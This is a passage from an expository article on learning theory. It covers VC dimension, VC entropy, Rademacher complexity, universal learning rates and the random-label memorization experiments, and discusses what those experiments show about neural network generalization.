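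Lines in the plane have d = 3. For four points the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which matches the maximum of 14 out of 16 labelings. For six points it gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32, exactly half of the 64 labelings. It always gives half when n = 2d, because the sum then contains the first d of the 2d binomial coefficients C(2d−1, k). These are symmetric, so the first d add up to as much as the last d.

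A linear classifier can produce the same number of labelings on every set of n points in general position, that is, with no accidental alignments. Choosing the points carefully can't increase that number.

With many parameters, the transition at 2d is sharp. For a linear classifier with 1,000 parameters, the formula gives these fractions:

| Points in general position | Share of labelings the classifier can produce |
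|---|---|
| 1,000 | all |
| 1,001 | all but two |
| 1,900 | about 99% |
| 2,000 | 50% |
| 2,100 | about 1.5% |

The linear classifier's VC dimension is 1,000 because it misses two of the 2^1001 possible labelings of 1,001 points. It would almost certainly fit randomly assigned labels until the number of points came close to 2,000. For linear classifiers, then, the VC dimension is about half the number of points the class can typically fit, so the theory's worst case doesn't exaggerate what the class can fit.

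### When the labels follow the geometry

Shattering and memorization both fix the class first and then require it to fit every labeling. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024) describe this order in *Memorization With Neural Nets*: "the network architecture comes first and the data comes later". In practice, engineers reverse the order by choosing a network for labeled data they already have. Dirksen and colleagues therefore ask how large a network must be to fit one particular labeled dataset.

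They answer with an algorithm that builds a network of threshold units for two classes, here called minus and plus.

1. Draw random flat boundaries through the input space until at least one of them separates each minus point from each plus point. Each boundary becomes a unit in the first layer.
2. Pick a minus point at random and build a second-layer unit that responds to it but to none of the plus points. The unit counts how many boundaries lie between an input and the chosen point, and responds if the count is smaller than it is for any plus point. It therefore also responds to other minus points nearby.
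3. Discard all the minus points that the new unit covers, and repeat the second step until none is left. The network outputs minus if any second-layer unit responds.

With enough boundaries, the region where a second-layer unit responds approaches a ball around its point that extends to the nearest plus point. The balls are large deep inside the minus region and have to be small only near the border between the classes. The size of the network then depends on how many balls it takes to cover each class while keeping every ball clear of the border.

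The bound on the number of units grows in proportion to the number of balls for the minus class but only with the logarithm of the number for the plus class, so treating the class that needs fewer balls as minus gives a smaller bound. The bound also depends on the distance between the classes and on the spread of the points within each ball. It doesn't depend on the number of data points, and a network of the same size exists even for infinitely many points with the same geometry. A bound for shattering must depend on the number of points, because a function class with finite VC dimension d cannot shatter d + 1 points.

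Dirksen and colleagues tested the algorithm on Two Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interleaved half circles that no straight line separates. Once the first layer was wide enough, the algorithm fitted the data almost every time, with far fewer units in the second layer than data points. When all the random boundaries passed through the origin, it never fitted the data, however many boundaries there were.

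The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't predict a network size for real images. The paper also tests the algorithm on such images, including the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

The guarantee depends on how the labeled points are arranged. On a line where minus and plus points alternate, no ball can cover two minus points without including a plus point between them, so the algorithm needs one second-layer unit for every minus point. Shuffling the labels of Two Moons would have much the same effect. Most balls would shrink until they held only a few points each, so the network would again grow with the number of points.

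## Does fixing the data distribution remove the problem?

In VC theory the adversary may choose a new data distribution for every sample size. Suppose a class shatters sets of every size and a learner has 100 examples. In the no-free-lunch argument, the adversary draws them uniformly from a shattered set of 200 points with random labels. The learner never sees about 61% of the points and can only guess their labels, so its error is about 30%. With 1,000 examples from the same distribution, its error would fall to 0.3%. To keep the error at 30%, the adversary has to switch to a shattered set of 2,000 points.

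In practice, collecting more data doesn't change the source. *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (2012) points out that a lower bound of this kind proves that a bad source exists but gives little information about how many examples other sources require. To take away the adversary's freedom, some researchers measure a class on random samples from one source, while others hold the source fixed and track the error as the sample grows.

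### Labelings of a typical sample

The growth function takes the maximum number of labelings over all datasets of size n. In the same 1971 paper, Vapnik and Chervonenkis also defined an average. Draw n points from a fixed source, count the labelings N that the class can produce on them, take the logarithm, and average over all possible draws:

H(n) = E[log₂ N(x₁, …, xₙ)].

The VC entropy H(n) lies between 0 and n, and it equals n if the class shatters almost every sample of n points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that uniform convergence holds under the given source if and only if H(n)/n tends to 0.

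Cover's formula counts the ways that lines in the plane can label points drawn uniformly from a square. A sample of 100 points has 9,902 labelings and an entropy of 13.3 bits, or 0.13 per point. For 1,000 points the entropy is 19.9 bits, or 0.02 per point. The entropy per point approaches zero as the sample grows, so the condition holds. If the distribution instead put every point on one line, 100 points would have only 200 labelings and an entropy of 7.6 bits.

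Fixing the data distribution doesn't help with sine-wave classifiers. They shatter almost every random sample from an interval, so the VC entropy H(n) equals n, and H(n)/n stays at 1 as the sample grows.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis prove that H(n)/n always approaches some limit c, and that (log₂ N)/n is close to c for nearly every large sample. If c is positive, a large random sample almost always contains a shattered subset making up a fixed fraction of its points. If c = 0.5, that fraction is at least 8%. Under a fixed source, shattered sets therefore prevent uniform convergence only if they appear in ordinary samples from that source.

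*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) compares this condition on the VC entropy, which allows arbitrarily slow convergence, with two stricter ones. The first uses the annealed entropy, which is the logarithm of the average number of labelings rather than the average of the logarithm, so rare samples with very many labelings count for more. If the annealed entropy also grows more slowly than n, the probability of a large excess error falls exponentially with n. The strictest condition uses the logarithm of the growth function and guarantees convergence for all data distributions.

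That is a serious limitation when the inputs are discrete. Any source of whole numbers puts nearly all its probability on finitely many of them, so the number of different points in a sample grows more slowly than n, and so does the entropy of every class. In *The Universal Glivenko-Cantelli Property*, van Handel (2010) shows that uniform convergence under each fixed source is a weaker property than finite VC dimension. For example, the class of all classifiers that label a finite set of whole numbers 1 and the rest 0 shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite, but uniform convergence holds for every source.

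The same class fails on the real line. If the source is uniform on an interval, some classifier in the class marks exactly the n sampled points. That set has frequency 1 in the sample and probability 0 under the source, so the gap between them is 1 for every n.

Digital data are always discrete. For example, there are 256^3,072 possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels. Because this number is finite, the entropy condition holds even for the class of all possible labelings of those images, but it takes effect only at sample sizes nobody could collect. A useful measure has to give a number at the sample size we have.

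### Fitting random labels on one sample

Rademacher complexity gives such a number. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and fix a sample x₁, …, xₙ. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class on that sample is

R = E[ max over h of (1/n)(σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) ],

where h runs over the classifiers in the class, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, like a coin toss. The expression after "max" is the share of points on which h agrees with the coin tosses minus the share on which it disagrees. R is therefore 1 minus twice the lowest error that the class can achieve on random labels, averaged over the tosses.

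Lines in the plane and three points in a row make a small example. There are eight equally likely sets of random labels:

| Random labels | How many | Best agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, −, +) and (−, +, −) | 2 | 2 of 3 points | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 |
| All others | 6 | 3 of 3 points | 1 |

The average is (2 × 1/3 + 6 × 1)/8 = 5/6. If the three points form a triangle, lines produce every labeling and R is 1.

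For larger samples, R is at most √(2 ln N / n), where N is again the number of labelings the class can produce on the sample. With 10,000 points in general position, lines can produce about 100 million labelings, so R is at most 0.061. If the points all lie on a single line, R is at most 0.045.

*Statistical Learning Theory* gives the corresponding guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

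true error ≤ training error + 2R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where R is the average of the empirical complexity over samples of size n. Replacing this average with the value on the sample at hand makes the last term about three times as large. For classifiers with outputs +1 and −1 the factor 2 is unnecessary, because each change of 0.1 in the error changes the agreement score by 0.2.

We can use this bound without knowing the data distribution, because we can calculate R from the sample alone. If the class has VC dimension d, R is at most of order √(d/n), so apart from constants the bound is never worse than the VC bound. It is much better when the sample falls in a region where the class is inflexible. But if the class can fit every labeling of the training sample, R is 1 and the bound is vacuous, which is why experiments that train real networks on random labels matter so much to the dispute.

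Fixing the data distribution removes the worst case over datasets but not the worst case over classifiers. Rademacher complexity still takes a maximum over every classifier in the class, including those that training would never find. Vapnik argues that this is unavoidable for a method that simply minimizes training error. By what he calls the key theorem of learning theory, such a method is sure to approach the best classifier in the class if and only if the largest amount by which training error understates true error, for any classifier in the class, shrinks to zero.

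### Learning curves for one source at a time

In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) give up uniform convergence and study the learning curve, the expected error as a function of the number of examples n. They consider only data distributions for which the class contains classifiers with error arbitrarily close to zero. A class is universally learnable at rate R(n) if a single algorithm has expected error at most C·R(cn) for every such distribution and every n. The constants C and c may depend on the distribution, whereas in the classical theory they must be the same for all distributions.

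Whether the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows can change the shape of the learning curve. Take a class of two classifiers that agree on a point a and disagree on a point b, and suppose the source produces b with probability p and a otherwise. Until b appears in the sample, the learner has to guess its label, so the expected error after n examples is p(1 − p)ⁿ/2. For any fixed p this falls exponentially. With p = 0.01 it is 0.0018 after 100 examples and about two in ten million after 1,000. But an adversary who can choose p again for each n would pick p = 1/(n + 1), which makes the error about 1/(5.4n). This worst-case error falls only as 1/n and is still 0.00018 at 1,000 examples.

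Bousquet and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial classes with one or two classifiers, the best possible rate is always exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. A class is in the last group if, for any algorithm and any rate, however slow, some source keeps the error above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. Under mild conditions, some algorithm still makes the error converge to zero for every source as the sample grows, even if the class contains all classifiers, but nobody can say in advance how many examples that takes.

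#### Littlestone trees

Two kinds of infinite tree determine which rate applies. A Littlestone tree has a point at each node and two branches below it, one for the label 0 and one for the label 1. For every finite path from the top, some classifier in the class must give each point the label of the branch taken below it.

A threshold classifier on the real line gives the label 1 to every number at or above its threshold and 0 to the rest. For these classifiers, a tree of points can start at 1/2. If its label is 1, the threshold is at most 1/2, and the next point is 1/4. If its label is 0, the threshold is above 1/2, and the next point is 3/4. Each label halves the remaining interval but never empties it, so the tree goes on forever.

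If the points and thresholds are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, no infinite tree exists. Suppose the top point is 100. If its label is 1, only 100 thresholds are consistent with it. A complete tree with d more levels needs 2^d different classifiers, so at most six more levels fit below that label. A larger number at the top allows a deeper tree, but the depth below the label 1 is always finite.

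A Littlestone tree describes a game in which an adversary presents points one by one, the learner predicts each label, and the adversary then reveals the true one. If the class has an infinite Littlestone tree, the adversary can follow a path down it and contradict the learner in every round. If the class has no such tree, the learner has a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence. Bousquet and colleagues turn this strategy into an algorithm with an exponential rate. They run it on several batches of training data and combine the results, because the strategy stops making mistakes at a random point, which could come very late in any one batch.

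#### VCL trees

The second kind of tree, the VCL (VC-Littlestone) tree, combines Littlestone's idea with shattering. The top node holds one point and has two branches. Each node on the next level holds two points and has four branches, one for each labeling of the pair. Nodes on the third level hold three points and have eight branches, and so on. Again, every finite path must match some classifier in the class.

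An infinite VCL tree requires much more than an infinite VC dimension, which means only that the class shatters some set of every size. Even after the learner knows the labels of all the earlier sets on a path, the classifiers consistent with those labels must shatter another, larger set.

The class of all classifiers on the whole numbers meets this requirement. A single source can spread probability 1/2 over one group of numbers, 1/4 over a second, 1/8 over a third and so on, with each group larger than the last by any factor we choose. However many examples the learner gets, it sees almost none of the numbers in groups far larger than its sample. If the labels are random, it is wrong on half of the unseen numbers on average. One source therefore contains a hard problem for every sample size, so the adversary doesn't have to change the source as the sample grows.

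The rates follow from the trees:

- A class with no infinite Littlestone tree has an exponential rate.
- A class with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree has the rate 1/n.
- A class with an infinite VCL tree has arbitrarily slow rates.

### Blocks of one, two, three and more points

An example from Bousquet and colleagues illustrates the difference between infinite VC dimension and an infinite VCL tree. The possible inputs form separate blocks, with one point in the first, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. Each classifier assigns 1 to some subset of the points in a single block and 0 to every other point.

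The class shatters every block, because it contains a classifier for every subset. There are blocks of every size, so the VC dimension is infinite, and no fixed number of examples is enough for all sources.

For any fixed source, however, a very simple rule learns quickly. It predicts 1 for points that have already appeared with the label 1 and 0 for everything else, so it can be wrong only about marked points that have not yet appeared. All the marked points lie in one finite block, so there is a smallest probability p among those the source can produce. The expected error after n examples is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which decreases exponentially in n.

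Littlestone trees lead to the same conclusion. Whichever point is at the top of the tree, labeling it 1 leaves only finitely many classifiers, so that side of the tree is finite. If the point is in block 50, for example, the classifier must mark a subset of that block, and only 2^49 classifiers remain. The huge shattered blocks further along no longer matter.

| Class | VC dimension | Infinite Littlestone tree | Infinite VCL tree | Best rate for a fixed source |
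|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on whole numbers | 1 | no | no | exponential |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | yes | no | 1/n |
| Disjoint blocks | infinite | no | no | exponential |
| Disjoint blocks and real thresholds together | infinite | yes | no | 1/n |
| All classifiers on whole numbers | infinite | yes | yes | arbitrarily slow |

A class with finite VC dimension has no infinite VCL tree, so it is guaranteed a learning rate of 1/n or faster. The table shows that an infinite VC dimension does not determine the rate. The sine class belongs in the last row because it shatters every finite subset of the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, which is enough to build an infinite VCL tree.

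The choice of algorithm also matters more than in the classical theory, where any rule that fits the training data perfectly learns a class of finite VC dimension. Bousquet and colleagues change the example so that the blocks have 2, 4, 8 and more points and each classifier marks at least half of its block. The class is still learnable at an exponential rate. But suppose the true labels are all 0 and the algorithm outputs a classifier that marks only points outside the sample. Such a classifier exists as long as the sample covers no more than half of some block, and it makes no training errors. For a suitable data distribution, the error of this algorithm falls as slowly as we like.

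Bousquet and colleagues admit that such examples are "somewhat artificial" and add more natural ones. Linear classifiers with positive weights can be learned at an exponential rate if the inputs are lists of whole numbers, but linear classifiers on continuous inputs are learned at the rate 1/n.

### What the rates leave out

Universal rates are too coarse to compare neural networks. A ReLU network of fixed size has finite VC dimension, so it has no infinite VCL tree. It can represent thresholds on a line, so it has an infinite Littlestone tree. Its best rate is therefore 1/n whether it has a hundred parameters or a billion. Size can still affect the constant in front of 1/n. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Antos and Lugosi, who constructed a class of VC dimension d for every d. For any algorithm learning that class, some fixed data distribution keeps the error at almost d/(2n)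 for infinitely many n.

If the weights are 64-bit numbers, the network represents only finitely many classifiers, and every finite class has an exponential rate. The digit-reading network with 1,322 parameters would have at most 2^84,608 classifiers, so the probability that some classifier with an error above 10% fits n examples perfectly is at most 2^84,608 × 0.9ⁿ. This bound is uninformative until n reaches about 557,000, when it drops below 1.

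The rates also get worse if the data are noisy, so that no classifier in the class is perfect. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, measure the excess error, which is the amount by which the learner's error exceeds the lowest error in the class. Finite classes keep the exponential rate. For infinite classes the same two trees decide the outcome:

| Trees | Perfect classifier available | Noisy data |
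|---|---|---|
| No infinite Littlestone tree | exponential | as close to exponential as we like |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | faster than 1/√n, possibly only just |
| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

For classes of finite VC dimension, the classical guarantee on noisy data is of order 1/√n. Lines in the plane belong in the middle row, so fixing the data distribution improves their rate on noisy data, but perhaps by too little to notice. The gains are large for classes without an infinite Littlestone tree, and for classes like the blocks, whose VC dimension is infinite although each distribution is manageable on its own.

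### Why ask for a guarantee in advance?

For a line in the plane, an engineer can use VC theory, but not learning curves, to calculate before collecting any data how many examples will be enough for any source. In the block example, no such number exists. If the source is uniform over a block and half of its points are marked, the simple rule needs about 3,900 examples to reach 1% error on a block of 1,000 points, and 3.9 billion on a block of a billion points. The error falls exponentially in both cases, but the learner can't know before the data arrive which block the examples will come from.

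Vapnik wants the strictest of his three conditions because his aim is "a learning machine for solving many different problems", so its guarantee has to hold for many different sources. He also considers a compromise for when the engineer knows that the source belongs to some limited family. Replacing the usual growth function with a generalized one for that family gives a tighter bound, but he concedes that the theory has no general method for calculating it.

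Bousquet and colleagues reply that nobody ever observes the worst-case curve. To measure it, a researcher would have to train on many data sources and keep only the highest error at each sample size. Practitioners plot the learning curve for one source, and it often falls faster than the classical theory predicts.

Each side is right about a different use of distribution-free guarantees. After training, fresh labeled examples from any source are enough to measure the classifier's error on that source, without a theory of capacity. Guarantees are most useful before then, and a distribution-free guarantee is the only kind available to someone who knows nothing about the source. But it does little to explain why a particular network does well on a particular source.

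### What a finite VC dimension costs

A class also has to contain a good classifier for the task, and for this the distribution that matters is the one over tasks. Kůrková and Sanguineti (2025), in *Networks with Finite VC Dimension*, fix a dataset of m points and draw the correct labeling at random. Each point can have its own probability of being labeled +1, but the labels must be independent. They then study how closely the best classifier in the class matches the labeling.

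The distance they use equals four times the share of points that the classifier gets wrong. Let μ be the average distance for the classifier in the class that does best on average. Kůrková and Sanguineti prove that the best classifier for the labeling actually drawn is at a distance of at least μ − λ with probability greater than

1 − G(m) · e^(−mλ²/8),

where G is the growth function. The bound has almost the same form as the one for uniform convergence. Each single classifier is very unlikely to come much closer to a random labeling than its average, and a class with few behaviors has few chances to be lucky.

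If all labelings are equally likely, every classifier is wrong on half the points on average, so μ = 2. For lines in the plane and 10,000 points, the theorem implies that every line gets at least 45% of the points wrong, except for fewer than one labeling in 50 trillion. For ReLU networks with L layers and W parameters, Kůrková and Sanguineti use the bound G(m) ≤ (4eLm)^(LW). On ten million points, a network with 5 layers and 1,000 parameters gets at least 40% wrong for practically every labeling, whatever its weights. (They also write that the VC dimension of ReLU networks grows exponentially with depth for a fixed number of parameters. Their own bound on the growth function contradicts this, and so do the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues, by which it grows roughly in proportion to depth.)

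A class small enough for uniform convergence cannot come close to most labelings. This is a modest limitation in practice, because a labeling drawn uniformly from all labelings has no pattern to learn. Suppose instead that the label at each point agrees with one classifier in the class with probability 95%. Then that classifier is wrong on about 5% of the points for almost every labeling drawn. Kůrková and Sanguineti conclude that success depends on how well the class matches the likely tasks, and that a small network is enough when the match is good.

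The stronger claim, that a network of moderate size approximates either almost all the relevant labelings well or almost none of them, depends on the labels being independent. Suppose we draw a random line and label each point by the side it falls on. Neighboring points now usually share a label. Some line fits each of these labelings perfectly, but no single line comes close to fitting most of them. Real tasks resemble this example more than independent coin tosses, since two similar photographs usually show the same kind of object.

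## What did the random-label experiments show?

Practitioners distrust the VC dimension mainly because of how large it is for the networks they train. *Is ERM enough?* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, uses the example of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 50 layers and about 25 million parameters. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers, and the slides put ResNet-50's above a billion. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the bounds leave out constants.

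ResNet-50 usually trains on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labeled photographs. If the VC dimension d is a billion, √(d/n) is about 28, but a bound on an error rate must be below 1 to be useful. Lowering it to 0.1 would take 100 billion photographs, and 0.01 would take ten trillion. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, objects that such guarantees may require "perhaps trillions or more" examples when thousands often suffice in practice. Accounting for the weights' limited precision only lowers the bound from 28 to 25, because 25 million weights at 32 bits each hold 800 million bits, which caps the VC dimension at 800 million.

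The bound could be this bad because the VC dimension is based on specially chosen points and overstates what the network can do with photographs. Or the network could be able to fit almost any labels on photographs, in which case limited flexibility can't be the reason it does well on new ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments that help to decide between these possibilities.

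### Training on meaningless labels

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a small color photograph of one of ten kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane", and kept these labels fixed during training. They then trained standard networks with the same settings as before. Two were reduced versions of Inception and AlexNet, then well-known convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The others were plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. All had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, or 24 to 35 per training image.

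These are the results without weight decay or data augmentation:

| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Every network fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly. Test accuracy on random labels stayed at about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes.

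Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with a larger network, Inception V3. It fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes, although nobody had tuned its settings for the task. When trained on the true labels, it correctly classified 99.5% of the training images and 59.8% of new ones.

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted CIFAR-10 in milder and harsher ways. When they randomized each label with some probability p, the network still fitted the whole training set, and its test error rose steadily with p until it reached 90%. So it learned whatever signal remained and memorized the rest. They then rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, rearranged each image differently, and replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks fitted all of these too, and they began fitting scrambled pixels and noise sooner than photographs with random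 labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie farther apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which fits the theory of separated points.

Memorizing random labels took only a few times longer than ordinary training. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) estimated from fitted curves that newer convolutional networks need about 12 passes through CIFAR-10 to get 95% of the true labels right and about 36 passes for random labels. With random pixels, the networks had not memorized the larger datasets after 100 passes when the batch size and learning rate grew with the dataset.

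### What regularization changed

Engineers often train networks with regularization, which discourages complicated solutions. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, dropout switches off random units, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images. If these methods kept the networks simple, they might explain the good test results.

Zhang and colleagues found that networks could still generalize without regularization. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network had a test accuracy of 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% without them. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where Inception V3 dropped from 77.84% to 59.80% without data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, still far above the 0.1% of random guessing. Data augmentation alone brought it back to 72.95%. Regularization also did little to prevent memorization, since Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the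 random ImageNet labels with both dropout and weight decay.

The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels, although on true labels weight decay raised its test accuracy from 76.07% to 77.36%. Zhang and colleagues report the failure but don't investigate it. It could mean that networks with small weights form a smaller class of functions, or only that training got stuck.

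*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found more cases of this kind by training convolutional networks with several regularizers, each at many strengths. Dropout, especially combined with training on slightly perturbed images, was the most effective at holding down accuracy on random labels while keeping the best accuracy on real validation images about the same. So a training procedure can be bad at memorizing and still good at learning, but the networks of 2016 did not need to be bad at memorizing to do well on new images.

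### Why a small network is enough

The same paper proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels, even arbitrary real numbers, on n different points in d dimensions. The proof builds the network directly.

1. Choose a direction along which no two points have the same position. This takes d weights and turns the points into numbers x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
2. Give the network n hidden units. Unit j outputs the amount by which its input exceeds a threshold bⱼ, and 0 below it. Place b₁ just before x₁ and each later threshold between two neighboring points.
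3. Set the n output weights from left to right. Unit 1 is the only one active at x₁, so its weight settles the first label. At x₂ only units 1 and 2 are active, so the second weight can correct whatever the first one produces there, and so on.

For example, three points at 1, 2 and 3 might have labels 1, 0 and 1, with unit thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. At the first point, only the first unit is active and it outputs 0.5, so its weight must be 2 to give a total of 1. At the second point, the first unit contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3, so the second unit's weight must be −6 to bring the total to 0. At the third point, the first two units contribute 5 − 9 = −4, so the third unit's weight must be 10 to raise the total to 1.

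For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the theorem's construction needs about 103,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the experiments. But it also needs 50,000 hidden units, and the plain networks tested had only 512 per layer, so the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, while the experiments show that training can find them.

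### What the result rules out

A measure that depends on the architecture, the training images and the training procedure, but not on the labels, has the same value for true and random labels, so it can't explain why the small Inception network does well on new photographs. With random labels, the gap between the network's training and test accuracy was 90 percentage points, so a valid guarantee based on the measure must allow a gap that large. The guarantee would allow the same gap for the true labels, where the actual gap was 14 points.

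Zhang and colleagues apply this argument to the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any single training example barely changes its predictions, whatever the data. Uniform stability would guarantee a small gap between training and test error on every data source, including one with random labels, so an algorithm that trains networks until they memorize their training data cannot be uniformly stable.

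Rademacher complexity is the average score of the best classifier in a class at fitting coin-toss labels. The random-label experiments used ten classes, but calling five of the CIFAR-10 classes plus and the other five minus turns random ten-class labels into fair coin tosses. A network that fits all the ten-class labels also fits all the coin tosses, so it scores 1, the maximum. One random labeling is enough to estimate the average, because changing a single label moves the best score by at most 2/50,000, which means the score for one labeling rarely differs from the average by more than about 0.01. The Rademacher complexity of these networks on real photographs is therefore at least about 0.99, and a bound that adds it to the training error is vacuous.

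The experiment also provides some evidence about shattering, but it doesn't establish the claim in the UBC slides that "Even AlexNet can shatter CIFAR-10". Shattering means producing every labeling, and Zhang and colleagues tried very few. (Their AlexNet also got about 90 of the 50,000 random labels wrong.) If a class could produce fewer than 5% of the two-class labelings, a randomly drawn labeling would be among them less than 5% of the time. A success is therefore good evidence that the class can produce at least 5% of them. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, such a class must shatter some subset of at least 24,800 of the photographs. That is enough to make the VC bound vacuous, since Sutherland's formula gives 1.30 for a VC dimension of 24,800 and 50,000 examples.

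The same problem arises in much simpler models. Zhang and colleagues fitted the handwritten digits of MNIST with a kernel method, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training images. Fitting it means solving a system with one equation and one unknown per training image, so it can match any labels exactly. Yet its test error was only 1.2%. They note that gradient descent on such a model tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, but small weights are not a full explanation either. When they preprocessed the images, the error fell to 0.6% while the overall size of the weights grew from about 220 to 390.

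### Artificial inputs and artificial labels

Two objections to the VC dimension are easy to confuse. According to the shattered-set objection, a network's VC dimension is large only because of strange inputs, such as the tables of basis vectors in the digit-reading proofs, and would be much smaller on realistic data. The random-label objection instead concerns ordinary photographs with meaningless labels.

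The random-label experiments support the second objection and count against the first. If high capacity depended on strange inputs, networks should have had trouble memorizing randomly labeled photographs, but they had almost none. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that, for datasets of the size they used, the VC dimension does not exaggerate what networks can do with real images, so it is a mistake to cite them as evidence that it does.

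The VC entropy or Rademacher complexity can be used to measure the class on samples from a realistic source, which addresses the worry about strange inputs but not the random-label objection, because neither measure depends on the photographs' real labels. A measure that distinguishes the run with real labels from the run with random labels has to depend on the labels or on the classifier that training found.

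The experiments answer only part of the shattered-set objection. They show that networks with over a million parameters can memorize 50,000 photographs and that Inception V3 can memorize most of a million, but not that ResNet-50 could memorize a billion. The part of ResNet-50's VC dimension far above the size of any dataset tested may well depend on unusual points or on weights that training would never find. Even so, the bound fails once the capacity is about as large as the training set.

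### Do networks also memorize real data?

Arpit and colleagues found that a network that can memorize random labels learns real data differently. They trained a network from 100 random starting points, each time for one pass through the data. With real data, the network got certain images right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run, as one would expect if it first learned patterns that some images share. With noise images, the differences in difficulty were no larger than chance would produce. With random labels on real images, difficulty varied somewhat, so the network still seemed to use patterns in the images.

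Arpit and colleagues next randomized 20% to 80% of the labels and tracked accuracy on clean validation images. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. They also counted the validation images whose predicted label changes under a tiny perturbation, which indicates how densely the boundaries between classes run through the data. This count was much higher for networks trained on noise, and it grew during training. They conclude that a measure of capacity that ignores the data is unlikely to explain why networks generalize.

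Arpit and colleagues reported that the number of passes through the data needed for memorization rises with the size of the dataset, and rises faster for noise than for real data. This may not hold generally, since Attri and Guth found that the number falls as the dataset grows, even for random labels. The results may differ because Arpit and colleagues used plain networks for this measurement and Attri and Guth used convolutional ones.

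A network can learn patterns and still keep track of individual images. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Becker, Konrad and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the true ImageNet labels. They also gave each image a fixed random label and trained one extra layer to predict it from the network's internal representation, without letting this second task affect the rest of the network. The extra layer got about 70% of the random labels right, but it failed when attached to an untrained network. The trained network had therefore kept enough detail to tell most of its training images apart.

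This accuracy is better understood as a property of one trained network. Becker and colleagues treat it as an estimate of Rademacher complexity, but that measure allows the whole network to adapt to the random labels. When they penalized the network for keeping such detail, its test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points, but the penalty made a different network less accurate on another dataset, CIFAR-100. So reducing memorization does not always improve predictions.

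Networks trained only on random labels still learn something about images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, showed that the first-layer weights come to vary along the same main directions as the image data. In some setups, a network that had memorized random labels then learned new images faster than one trained from scratch, but in others it learned more slowly. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports that the inner layers of memorizing networks retain considerable ability to generalize even as the networks' own predictions get worse.

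Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels from different starting points. The networks agreed on the training images, but on new images each grew more confident while they increasingly disagreed with each other. Networks with the same architecture, trained on the same images with their true labels, mostly agreed.

### Did the experiments kill the theory?

Zhang and colleagues republished their paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. The new version explains more clearly that a measure of generalization can't be a good one if it comes out the same on natural and randomized data. It also informally defines effective capacity as the size of the set of models that training can reach. A new section reviews tighter bounds and work on how training favors certain solutions, and concludes that a full mathematical account is still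 missing. An accompanying commentary, *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, adds that several newer complexity measures correlate only weakly with generalization.

*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that the experiments ended the hope of showing that the networks reachable by training form a simple class, though it admits that its title exaggerates. Its precise claim is sound, but it covers only measures that depend on the class and on features of the algorithm that do not involve the data.

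The essay is less careful when it argues that, if the VC results are tight, a network with even 100,000 parameters should be useless on new data. A vacuous upper bound doesn't imply this, because it allows any gap between training and test error, including zero, and the matching lower bound applies only to the least favorable data source. The success of neural networks therefore never contradicted VC theory, which gave no useful guarantee for them. The essay also plays down regularization, which made a difference of 18 points on ImageNet.

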